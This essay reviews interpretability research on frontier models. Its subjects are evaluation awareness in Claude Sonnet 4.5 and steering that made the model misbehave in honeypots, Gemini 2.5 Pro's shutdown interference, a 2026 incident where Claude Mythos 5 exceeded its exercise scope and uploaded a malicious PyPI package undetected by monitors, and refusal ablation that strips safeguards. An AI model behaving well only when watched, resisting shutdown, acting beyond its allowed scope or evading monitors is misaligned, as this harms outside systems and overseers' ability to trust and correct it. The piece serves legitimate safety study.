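The best-known case comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. One test used 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that each gave the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in over 80% of them it wrote that the scenario looked like a test.

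Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, its score is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report for that model, describes how researchers looked for this awareness in its activations and tried to suppress it.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared its features early in the model's later training with those in the finished model. On the honeypot prompts, the feature that grew most responds to false statements and made-up terms and promotes words such as "fake" and "suspicious". They measured this growth on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about tests can't explain it. The feature that grew second most was labelled as refusal and cautious language.

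The researchers also amplified the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The researchers took Sonnet 4.5's logits and added the amount by which each exceeded Sonnet 4's. If "test" scored 2 in Sonnet 4 and 3 in Sonnet 4.5, it would score 4 in the amplified version. This version mentioned tests more often, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned one. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be somewhat aware of tests even when it doesn't mention them.

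To test whether the awareness affected behaviour, the researchers steered against 14 vectors at every token. Ten were autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four each came from a single pair of prompts. One was the activation at the last token of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the last token of "The following is a real scenario".

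All 14 vectors made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often in the honeypots. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of the scenarios. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts. The effect varied a lot between tests.

| Test | Remarked on being tested, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered |
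|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Any strong disturbance might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also steered along ten random autoencoder features. These reduced remarks about tests by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions in roughly 1,000 honeypot replies. A rate of 8 or 9 misaligned replies in 100 is therefore very unlikely to be luck, even for the best of 14 vectors.

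However, the control is weaker for the prompt-pair vectors, because the researchers did not standardise their lengths. The random vectors had the same length as the other autoencoder features. If the best prompt-pair vector was longer than the random vectors, it also disturbed the model more.

### What transferred from refusal

This is good evidence that the method transfers. The researchers found a direction by subtraction, steered along it and changed an important behaviour in a leading commercial model. One pair of prompts was enough here, but the method isn't reliable, as the honesty vector in AuditBench showed.

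Evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 was convenient to study for much the same reasons as refusal. A single prompt could trigger it, and it was usually stated in the model's output, so the researchers could see whether steering had reduced it. They would have had much less evidence if it had not appeared in the output.

The case gives little evidence that the findings transfer. All the vectors reduced the model's remarks about tests, but only some caused misbehaviour. Anthropic suspects that the model's representations of evaluation awareness are complex and multidimensional, as later researchers found for refusal.

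### Whether steering removed the awareness

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes the steering as getting Sonnet "to not think it was in an evaluation". That may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

The vector may instead have combined awareness with something else. Suppose the first number in an activation represents awareness of a test, the second represents caution, and the vector is (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting 5 units of it lowers awareness by 4 and caution by 3. The model then mentions tests less and misbehaves more, even if its awareness never affected its behaviour. Anthropic raises this possibility but considers it less likely, because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad conduct. That argument is reasonable but not strong, since steering along the refusal direction also changed many traits that the prompts used to find it did not mention.

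The steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one honeypot, the model plays an assistant that has been sharing a company's techniques with students and could delete the evidence during a maintenance window. The model refused when it wasn't steered, and didn't mention a test. With steering, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for a misaligned reply. Anthropic suggests that the model may have started taking every available action, or that its reasoning had deteriorated.

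Damaged reasoning can't easily explain every case. In a longer audit, the model had to train a content filter and had access to real user data marked "DO NOT USE". With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy. A change of belief doesn't obviously explain the choice either, because if the model now took the users to be real, it had more reason to protect them. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may remind the model of its ethical principles, and that steering removes the reminder.

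In most of the misbehaviour, the model complied with harmful instructions or went along with leading scenarios rather than pursuing its own goals. Removing a refusal direction also makes models comply with harmful instructions, and a refusal feature grew during Sonnet 4.5's training. It would be useful to know how much the awareness vectors overlap with the model's refusal direction.

The researchers also checked whether the features matter when the model is not steered. They sampled 1,000 replies to the honeypots from an earlier version of the model, which occasionally misbehaved. Among replies that did not mention a test, the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance, so they seem to play a small role in the model's behavior without steering.

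Stronger evidence that steering can do what Nanda describes comes from models with a known difference between test and deployment behaviour. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Hua and colleagues trained such models, then used steering to make them show their deployment behaviour on prompts that would normally trigger their test behaviour. However, the difference was planted in these models and may be simpler than whatever Sonnet 4.5 learned.

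The 8% figure shows that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour was fragile, but it does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The honeypots closely resembled scenarios used in training, and the researchers had adjusted the steering strength to get large effects without making the model incoherent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concludes that the original tests measured evaluation awareness, not alignment. Anthropic concludes more moderately that awareness explains part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. Even with the most harmful vector, the finished model misbehaved less often than Sonnet 4 in the honeypots. But if steering removed only some of the awareness, awareness could also explain part of the remaining improvement.

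### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5. According to Hua, steering again reduced remarks about being tested but had little effect on misaligned actions. Anthropic had stopped training on honeypot-like prompts by then, and Hua guesses that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well.

Hua wished Anthropic had steered the model until it never mentioned tests. Another commenter replied that this might not remove the model's awareness of being tested, because the vector could instead make it less willing to say controversial things or less aware of what influences its decisions. The result for Opus 4.5 is therefore ambiguous, since its good behaviour may not have depended on recognising tests, or the steering may have suppressed its remarks about tests without removing the recognition.

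Anthropic also monitored Opus 4.5's features to investigate possible dishonesty, after the model left out concerning information about Anthropic in some tests. It also reported that the model internally conflates role-play with deception. If the same features respond to both, their activity alone can't show that an omission was meant to deceive.

Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview's activations at scale in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the work on that model, lists features with labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "strategic manipulation". Such a feature can help an investigator find a suspicious transcript, but its label is only an interpretation of what the feature responds to.

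Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, although this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. Examining these representations can provide information that replies can't, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a useful answer about another worrying behaviour without using activations. In an experiment by other researchers, models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism so they could finish their tasks, which looked like self-preservation. The DeepMind team studied this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish the task and was unsure which instruction took priority. When the team made the priority clear in the prompt, the resistance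 stopped. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents this study as an example of testing an explanation by finding a minimal change to the prompt that stops a behaviour.

The clearer instruction was a useful test for self-preservation, because a model determined to avoid shutdown might have resisted it too. The result doesn't completely rule out self-preservation, since a model with a weak preference for staying on might still obey a clear order. But confusion about the instructions explains the behaviour more simply, and steering could hardly have made the case for that explanation much stronger.

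Changing the prompt is less useful against evaluation awareness, because a model told that a scenario is real may still treat it as a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that sufficiently realistic tests are very difficult to build. Steering has an advantage because it doesn't depend on the model accepting the scenario as real.

### Attacks on real systems in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

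Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that the internet around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic took this as evidence of what the model believed. Anthropic later decided that the model's statements alone did not justify such strong claims, and investigated whether the model really held this belief.

Most of the evidence came from behavioural experiments. When the researchers showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the point where it was about to commit to the upload, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model kept acting outside the exercise about 45%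 of the time with or without the added evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

Anthropic then used two tools to look for doubts that the model had not written down. Natural language autoencoders describe activations in words, and the T-lens compares an activation with the average activation just before a given word. In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the T-lens detected words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The autoencoders' descriptions indicated that the environment was real in 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called it simulated.

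These results fit the idea that Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts, but there are other explanations. Natural language autoencoders can invent details, and one that describes a payment page as real may be describing how the page looks rather than what the model believes about it. But when applied to the reasoning of another model from the incidents, an internal research model also on the real internet, the same tools detected no unspoken belief that the environment was real. That makes the Mythos 5 result somewhat more credible, though a comparison with Mythos 5 in a genuine simulation would be better.

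Anthropic also looked for rationalisation in the answers Mythos 5 gave when researchers interrupted the transcript to question it. The tool consistently gave descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" for 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers that called the model's actions harmless and its environment simulated. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may just have been summarising the text.

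The research model gave similar results. When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 replies. In 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated, and 10 of the 210 showed a consistent sign of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable sign in replies where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. That comparison is weak if it used only the 15 remaining replies, because a sign that appears in 5% of replies would be missing from all 15 about half the time by chance.

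Anthropic says the Mythos 5 findings are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. This seems right, because the internal evidence agreed with a conclusion that the behavioural experiments had already made likely, but would not have supported it alone.

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43 in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident for the institute through simulated replications and questioning. They found that the model often attacked even where its answer to a direct question was that attacking would harm real people.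 They therefore needed only behavioural evidence to show that its actions conflicted with its stated view of the harm.

Internal methods might contribute more to monitoring. Anthropic found that its new chain-of-thought monitors would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that reads activations might be less prone to this error. But before acting on its alarms, a developer would need to know how often it raises them when the environment really is simulated.

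### Flaws that nobody noticed

The researchers studying Sonnet 4.5 knew what to look for because the model kept mentioning tests. If it had recognised them without saying so, it could have had the same perfect score and raised much less suspicion. The researchers compared features and found none related to deception or secrecy, but Anthropic warns that the experiments were "far from airtight" and do not rule out deception.

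Pre-release auditing as a whole has had at least one known failure. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits did not warn it of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed in the PyPI incident. It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

Suppose ten released models each have a serious hidden flaw, and internal methods reveal only one of these flaws. The public record would contain one impressive case report and nine audits that found nothing, which would look just like audits of models with no flaw. To estimate how often a method misses flaws, researchers would need to test it on a full set of flaws discovered in other ways, such as through incidents, and publish the failures as well as the successes.

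## Whether refusal was studied because it matters or because it is easy

Nobody yet knows how often internal methods miss serious flaws in frontier models. Much of the confidence in these methods therefore comes from behaviours where success is easy to confirm, and refusal is the best known. Researchers have argued since 2024 about how much confidence refusal can support. Some think it was a sensible choice because developers and users already cared about it. Others suspect that researchers tend to choose problems like refusal because they yield results.

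### The argument under the 2024 post

The dispute began in the comments under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which appeared on 27 April 2024. One reader objected to treating refusal as a safety matter. The reader argued that a model that does what its user asks isn't misaligned, or is at most misaligned with "corporate censorship policies". The best reason the reader could see for studying refusal was that developers should at least be able to make a model follow a policy against a user's wishes.

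Neel Nanda replied that this was "interpretability work, not directly safety work". The team had wanted to test their techniques and their understanding of the model by seeing whether insights about its internals could do anything useful on a real task. He thought they had tentatively succeeded, though less than he would have liked. He also thought refusal was worth studying, because future models may be able to help terrorists make biological weapons, and it will then matter whether users can get around their refusals. But he didn't think refusal was very relevant to deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

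The project's supervisor claimed that the methods would transfer, not that findings about refusal would also be true of deception. Another commenter objected that a new way to remove refusals is useful only if it improves on existing ways, and the post included no such comparison. Other researchers had already removed refusals cheaply by fine-tuning models on harmful examples. The commenter therefore saw no reason to think it any less likely that "your techniques are fake and your models of interpretability are wrong". In the commenter's view, the main advantage of working on a practical problem is that it comes with well-tuned baselines, which the team had not used.

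Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought this was too harsh. He argued that searching a model for anything interpretable and finding a feature for Arabic text doesn't show much, because a large model is bound to contain something that looks neat. The refusal team, however, had first picked one of a fairly small number of practically important topics and then found something interesting there. Shah agreed that the result didn't beat well-tuned baselines, but he thought it should rule out some versions of the idea that interpretability's results come from "an extreme streetlight effect", the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. The critic had not realised that this was the argument, and agreed that it made the results "slightly better".

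The field's interests seem to have limited the team's choice of topic, but the team was still free to change its approach, and did so after the search for a circuit gave little insight.

Another commenter made a more general case for topics like refusal. Interpretability researchers can easily misread their evidence and think they have found something profound, and the commenter cited their own earlier work, which had turned out to be "importantly incomplete". Researchers can guard against this by checking every step of an explanation exhaustively, which is very hard with neural networks, or by doing something hard that existing techniques can't do on a real system. If the second approach works, the theory is at least real enough to produce something of value, even if some of its details are wrong. The commenter didn't think refusal was necessarily more relevant to existential risk than,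 for example, hallucination, but favored it because many people cared about it and it was hard.

Much of the remaining discussion was about whether ablation is better than fine-tuning. The critic doubted that anyone looking for the best way to remove refusals would choose ablation. Nanda answered that it could jailbreak a 70-billion-parameter model in minutes, with no training. He considered a new technique a partial victory even if it was slightly worse than fine-tuning, but accepted that others might reasonably require it to be better. The BadLlama project had removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, but Nanda later pointed out that one of its authors used ablation on Llama 3 70B, though with Arditi's help. Thousands of "abliterated" models have since appeared, and three of them have more than 100,000 downloads each, according to Nanda's retrospective comment under *Refusal in LLMs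 is mediated by a single direction*.

This is decent evidence that ablation is cheaper and more convenient than fine-tuning, but it does less to answer the critic's doubt about the theory. People who download these models confirm that ablation stops refusals, which the original experiments had already shown. They don't learn whether it would work on a problem that nobody can yet solve by fine-tuning.

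### Easy problems and missing baselines

Before the refusal study, Stephen Casper had complained that safety-minded interpretability researchers mostly studied toy models and toy tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that he made some of its points earlier. He also objected that researchers rarely explained why they had chosen a task, so readers couldn't tell whether they had tried others and dropped them. Toy tasks also tend to have simple solutions, which makes it easy for a person to guess what the network is doing. Researchers won't have this advantage on the problems that matter, because engineers use neural networks for problems whose solutions they can't write down.

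Casper's example of a missing baseline came from research on image models. Feature visualisation creates an artificial image that strongly activates a neuron, to show what the neuron responds to. A simpler method is to look at the real images that activate it most. When researchers asked people to predict a neuron's responses, people did better with the real images than with the artificial ones. Casper advised against giving a difficult and interesting method extra credit for doing what an easy one already does.

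He wanted researchers to judge a method by whether it helps them predict how a model will handle new inputs, control the model by editing it, or replace it with a simpler program. The refusal study does much better by this standard than the work he was criticising, because it used popular chat models and changed their behaviour in a way anyone could see. But the post did not compare ablation with fine-tuning, a fault it shares with that earlier work. Such comparisons do not always favour interpretability methods. Bas and Novak, for example, found that prompting beat steering at imitating public figures.

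### The streetlight charge

In December 2024, John Wentworth made a much broader accusation in *The Field of AI Alignment*, that most AI safety researchers work on problems because they are easy rather than because they are "plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival". The essay doesn't mention refusal. Wentworth takes the accusation as given and tries to explain how the field got into this state.

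The main explanation is selection. Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, even when its developers can't check its answers. After a few months, she correctly concludes that she is making no progress and leaves for another area. Bob chooses an easier problem and soon has results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. It is easy to see that Bob is making progress on something, but very hard to measure whether his work makes catastrophe less likely. If this happens across a field, most of the people who remain will be working on easy problems.

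Wentworth adds a second explanation, that people flinch from hard problems. A researcher glimpses the real difficulty, sees nowhere to start, and switches to a simpler version. She finds a reason to think the simpler version will help only after she has switched.

The history of the refusal project fits the selection story quite well. Arditi and Obeso became known for a simpler idea that they tried after their search for a circuit stalled, and if they had kept looking for the circuit, they might have had nothing to publish. But the selection story would explain the popularity of refusal research whether or not the research is valuable, so its popularity is poor evidence for or against its value. Wentworth accepts that under the selection story, the easy problems could still turn out to be the right ones.

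Shah's argument from the 2024 thread does not answer Wentworth, because they are discussing different kinds of streetlight effect. Shah was responding to the worry that researchers search a model until they find something that looks interpretable, while Wentworth was complaining about which problems they choose to work on. Research on refusal can be well defended against the first worry, because researchers cared about refusal before anyone knew it would be easy to control. It is harder to defend against the second, since Nanda himself had said refusal was not very relevant to deceptive alignment.

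A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay wrote that much of what it calls streetlighting is actually "correct prioritization by tractability". A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* used the streetlight joke to argue similarly that it makes sense to look under the lamp first, because if the keys are there, you will find them sooner.

Looking under the lamp first can make sense even when the keys are probably somewhere else. Suppose there is a 10% chance they are under the lamp, where a search takes one minute, and a 90% chance they are in the dark park, where a search takes an hour. Starting under the lamp takes an average of 1 + 0.9 × 60 = 55 minutes, compared with 60 + 0.1 × 1 = 60.1 minutes for starting in the park.

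But the drunk in the joke knows that he lost his keys in the park, so even one minute under the lamp is wasted. The advice also works only if the searcher leaves the lamp when the minute is up. Wentworth's selection story is most persuasive here, because it predicts that researchers will stay where they keep getting results. A quick look at refusal in 2024 is easy to defend, but it is harder to defend a large part of the field still studying it years later.

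### The pragmatic defence

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given the fullest defence of working on convenient problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team said it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It was disappointed by its own and others' progress, and it thought partial understanding had already proved useful.

The team now starts from a goal that would help advanced AI go well, which it calls a North Star. Researchers usually can't test their progress towards such a goal directly because it concerns models that don't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. For example, auditing a model with a planted goal is a proxy task for identifying hidden goals in future systems. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would make researchers think they had got closer to the North Star.

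The team also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought. It learned this partly from its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a few features, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. It learned more from practical tests, such as checking whether probes built on autoencoder features worked better on unfamiliar data. The team had expected them to, but this was mostly false. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, too, autoencoder features did no better than a vector from a single pair of prompts.

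As an example of how to test an explanation, the team's essay cites the prediction that ablating the refusal direction would jailbreak models. The team values such predictions because anyone can check them without accepting the theory behind them. Finding a feature that seems to represent refusal would be much weaker evidence.

The team believes that most of interpretability's contributions to safety so far have been about method. Facts about a current model are seldom directly useful for future ones, but discovering them shows which methods work. For example, the team found features that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing, and values them more as evidence that autoencoders can reveal unexpected facts than for what it learned from them about hallucination.

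This is a good reply to the objection that refusal isn't deception, because testing a method only requires a real behaviour and a result that is easy to check. But accepting it means giving up most of the case that findings about refusal apply to other behaviours. The value of the work then depends on whether a method's success with refusal predicts success elsewhere. There is already some reason to doubt this, since the steering methods that worked best on refusal in Siu and colleagues' benchmark had no similar advantage on hallucination.

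The team's own standards also partly support the critics. It considers comparison with baselines crucial when the contribution is a method, which is what the critic had asked for in 2024. It prefers neglected topics, and refusal is no longer one. For open-ended exploration, it recommends settings that resemble important aspects of future systems, and its examples include reasoning models, real cases of deception and whether models have goals, but not refusal. The programme therefore justifies the first study of the refusal direction better than it justifies another refinement of it.

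The team warns that a proxy can also mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Refusal carries a similar risk, because methods repeatedly improved on a behaviour with clear labels and plenty of examples may come to depend on both.

### Critics of the pragmatic programme

Some critics think the programme aims too low. One commenter argued that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their work would change the world, and it would have been even harder if they had considered only work that would be useful within ten years. The commenter thought much of the AI safety field had given up on fundamental progress, and wanted more research that could explain something basic about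 intelligence. If such research succeeded, people would know in advance that a solution would work. The commenter added that pragmatic interpretability was still more principled than most of the work being criticised.

Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. For example, monitoring a model's chain of thought might prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that beforehand. Nanda agreed, saying he doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thinks incremental work can greatly reduce the risk. The two sides mainly disagreed about how reliably such work helps. The commenter thought it could easily do harm. Shah accepted at least a 10% chance that any given part of the safety community would make things worse, but still expected the work to help on average.

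The team anticipated some of this criticism. It concedes that undirected basic research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it the field should do. The team claims only that the field currently does too much because researchers enjoy it. This claim is hard to assess, and the team admits that it struggles to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

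The team's leading example doesn't entirely support its recommended process, either. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Sonnet 4.5 experiments began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check, but not very helpful during the research. The DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover. That may be true, but the example is still better evidence for checking results against a task than for starting from one.

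A pragmatist can say that Arditi and Obeso were right to stop studying the circuit when a simpler approach worked. Someone who wants deeper science can reply that they stopped just as they reached the interesting question of how the model gets from a harmful request to a written refusal. Later studies returned to this question, though a researcher who cared only about jailbreaking models would have had little reason to run them.

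Another commenter thought the programme relied too much on problems that occur naturally in current models. Future systems may be very expensive to evaluate, aware of their situation and working against their overseers. Current models mostly lack these properties, so the commenter wanted researchers to build them in. Prefilling, for example, can extract secrets from today's models, but perhaps only because they don't expect it. Researchers could train a model to expect prefilling and then see whether the technique still works.

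A commenter who replied in defence of the programme accepted artificial models built to test one narrow property, but doubted that researchers would discover much of general value by exploring them freely. The two commenters eventually largely agreed that free exploration works better in real models, but still differed over how much to rely on artificial ones for testing methods.

The same idea could make refusal a more demanding test. Ordinary chat models are not trained to hide their refusals, either in their text or in their activations. Researchers could train a model to decline harmful requests by giving subtly useless answers, and penalise it whenever its activations moved along the original refusal direction. If difference in means still found a direction that controlled the behaviour, this would be better evidence that the method can work despite concealment. The model would still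 be artificial, but the researchers would know what it had learned to hide.

### How much should success on refusal change anyone's mind?

The dispute is partly about how strongly success on refusal supports using a method elsewhere. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we initially give a method a 50% chance of being general, meaning that it would also work on deception and hidden goals.

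If 100 of 200 methods are general, a method picked at random has a 50% chance of being general. Refusal is an easy test, so 95 of the general methods might pass it, along with 90 of the others. A method that passed would then have a 51% chance of being general, only about one percentage point higher than before. If 60 of the general methods and only 10 of the others passed a harder test, a method that passed that test would have an 86% chance of being general.

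The table adds the effect of a failure and two variations. Every row starts from 50%.

| Test (all numbers invented) | General methods that pass | Other methods that pass | Chance of being general after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, as an easy test | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| A harder test | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Refusal, if it is harder than it looks | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
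| A harder test with unreliable labels | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

Even a general method passes the harder test less often than it passes the refusal test. But the strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how much more often general methods pass than other methods do. General methods are 6 times as likely as others to pass the harder test, but only about 1.06 times as likely to pass the refusal test. It would therefore take around 33 independent successes on tests as easy as refusal to match one success on the harder test. Repeating the refusal experiment in more chat models wouldn't provide independent successes. If refusal is easy to control in one model for reasons unrelated to deception, it will probably be easy to control in the others for the same reasons.

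An easy test is more useful when a method fails it than when the method passes. In the first row, a failure lowers the estimate from 50% to 33%. This is one reason to try new methods on refusal before anything harder, since doing so takes little effort and can eliminate some that don't work.

The 90% may be too high, since refusal may look easy only because the 2024 study succeeded. According to the team's post, Rimsky and colleagues had steered models' multiple-choice answers towards and away from refusal in 2023, but could not bypass refusals in free text. Nanda commented on the post that his team had also found this hard until it tried ablation. If only half of non-general methods would pass, success on refusal raises the estimate to 66%.

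Nanda might also object to starting at 50%, since he already expected the single-direction result. For someone who starts at 90%, passing the easy test raises the estimate to just 90.5%.

The 2024 critic would probably say that the method had not passed any meaningful test. If passing means removing refusals better than well-tuned fine-tuning does, the original post did not include that test, and the estimate stays at 50%. This standard is strict for a first result, but it is useful because methods based on a wrong theory would rarely meet it.

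Shah's point was about how the researchers chose their topic, and the same kind of calculation shows why that choice matters. Suppose a method that isn't general has a 20% chance of working on any one topic, and a general method has a 95% chance. If researchers try ten unrelated topics and report only the best result, a method that isn't general still has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of giving them something to report. A general method would almost certainly do so too, so success raises the probability that the method is general only from 50% to about 53%. If they instead commit to one topic beforehand, success raises it to 83%. Refusal is probably somewhere in between, because the field's interests narrowed the choice of topic without determining it.

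Wentworth would presumably object to the definition of "general", because even the harder test uses a current model, and success on it may be little evidence about a much more capable system that is trying to defeat the method. The DeepMind team accepts that its proxies are imperfect, but it considers tests on naturally occurring problems, such as Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness, one of the best available ways to predict what will work on future models. When the available proxies are very poor, it usually recommends waiting for more advanced models that provide better ones. The two sides disagree about how similar future systems will be to current ones, and experiments on refusal cannot settle that.

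The last row of the table is the best argument for studying refusal. If the labels for deception are unreliable, a poor method may pass the test by detecting something else. In that row, success on the harder test raises the estimate to only 60%, and such a test may cost far more to run. Researchers may therefore learn the most from behaviours that provide a harder test than refusal but are still easy to recognise. Emergent misalignment is one candidate, and evaluation awareness is another when the model mentions it in writing.
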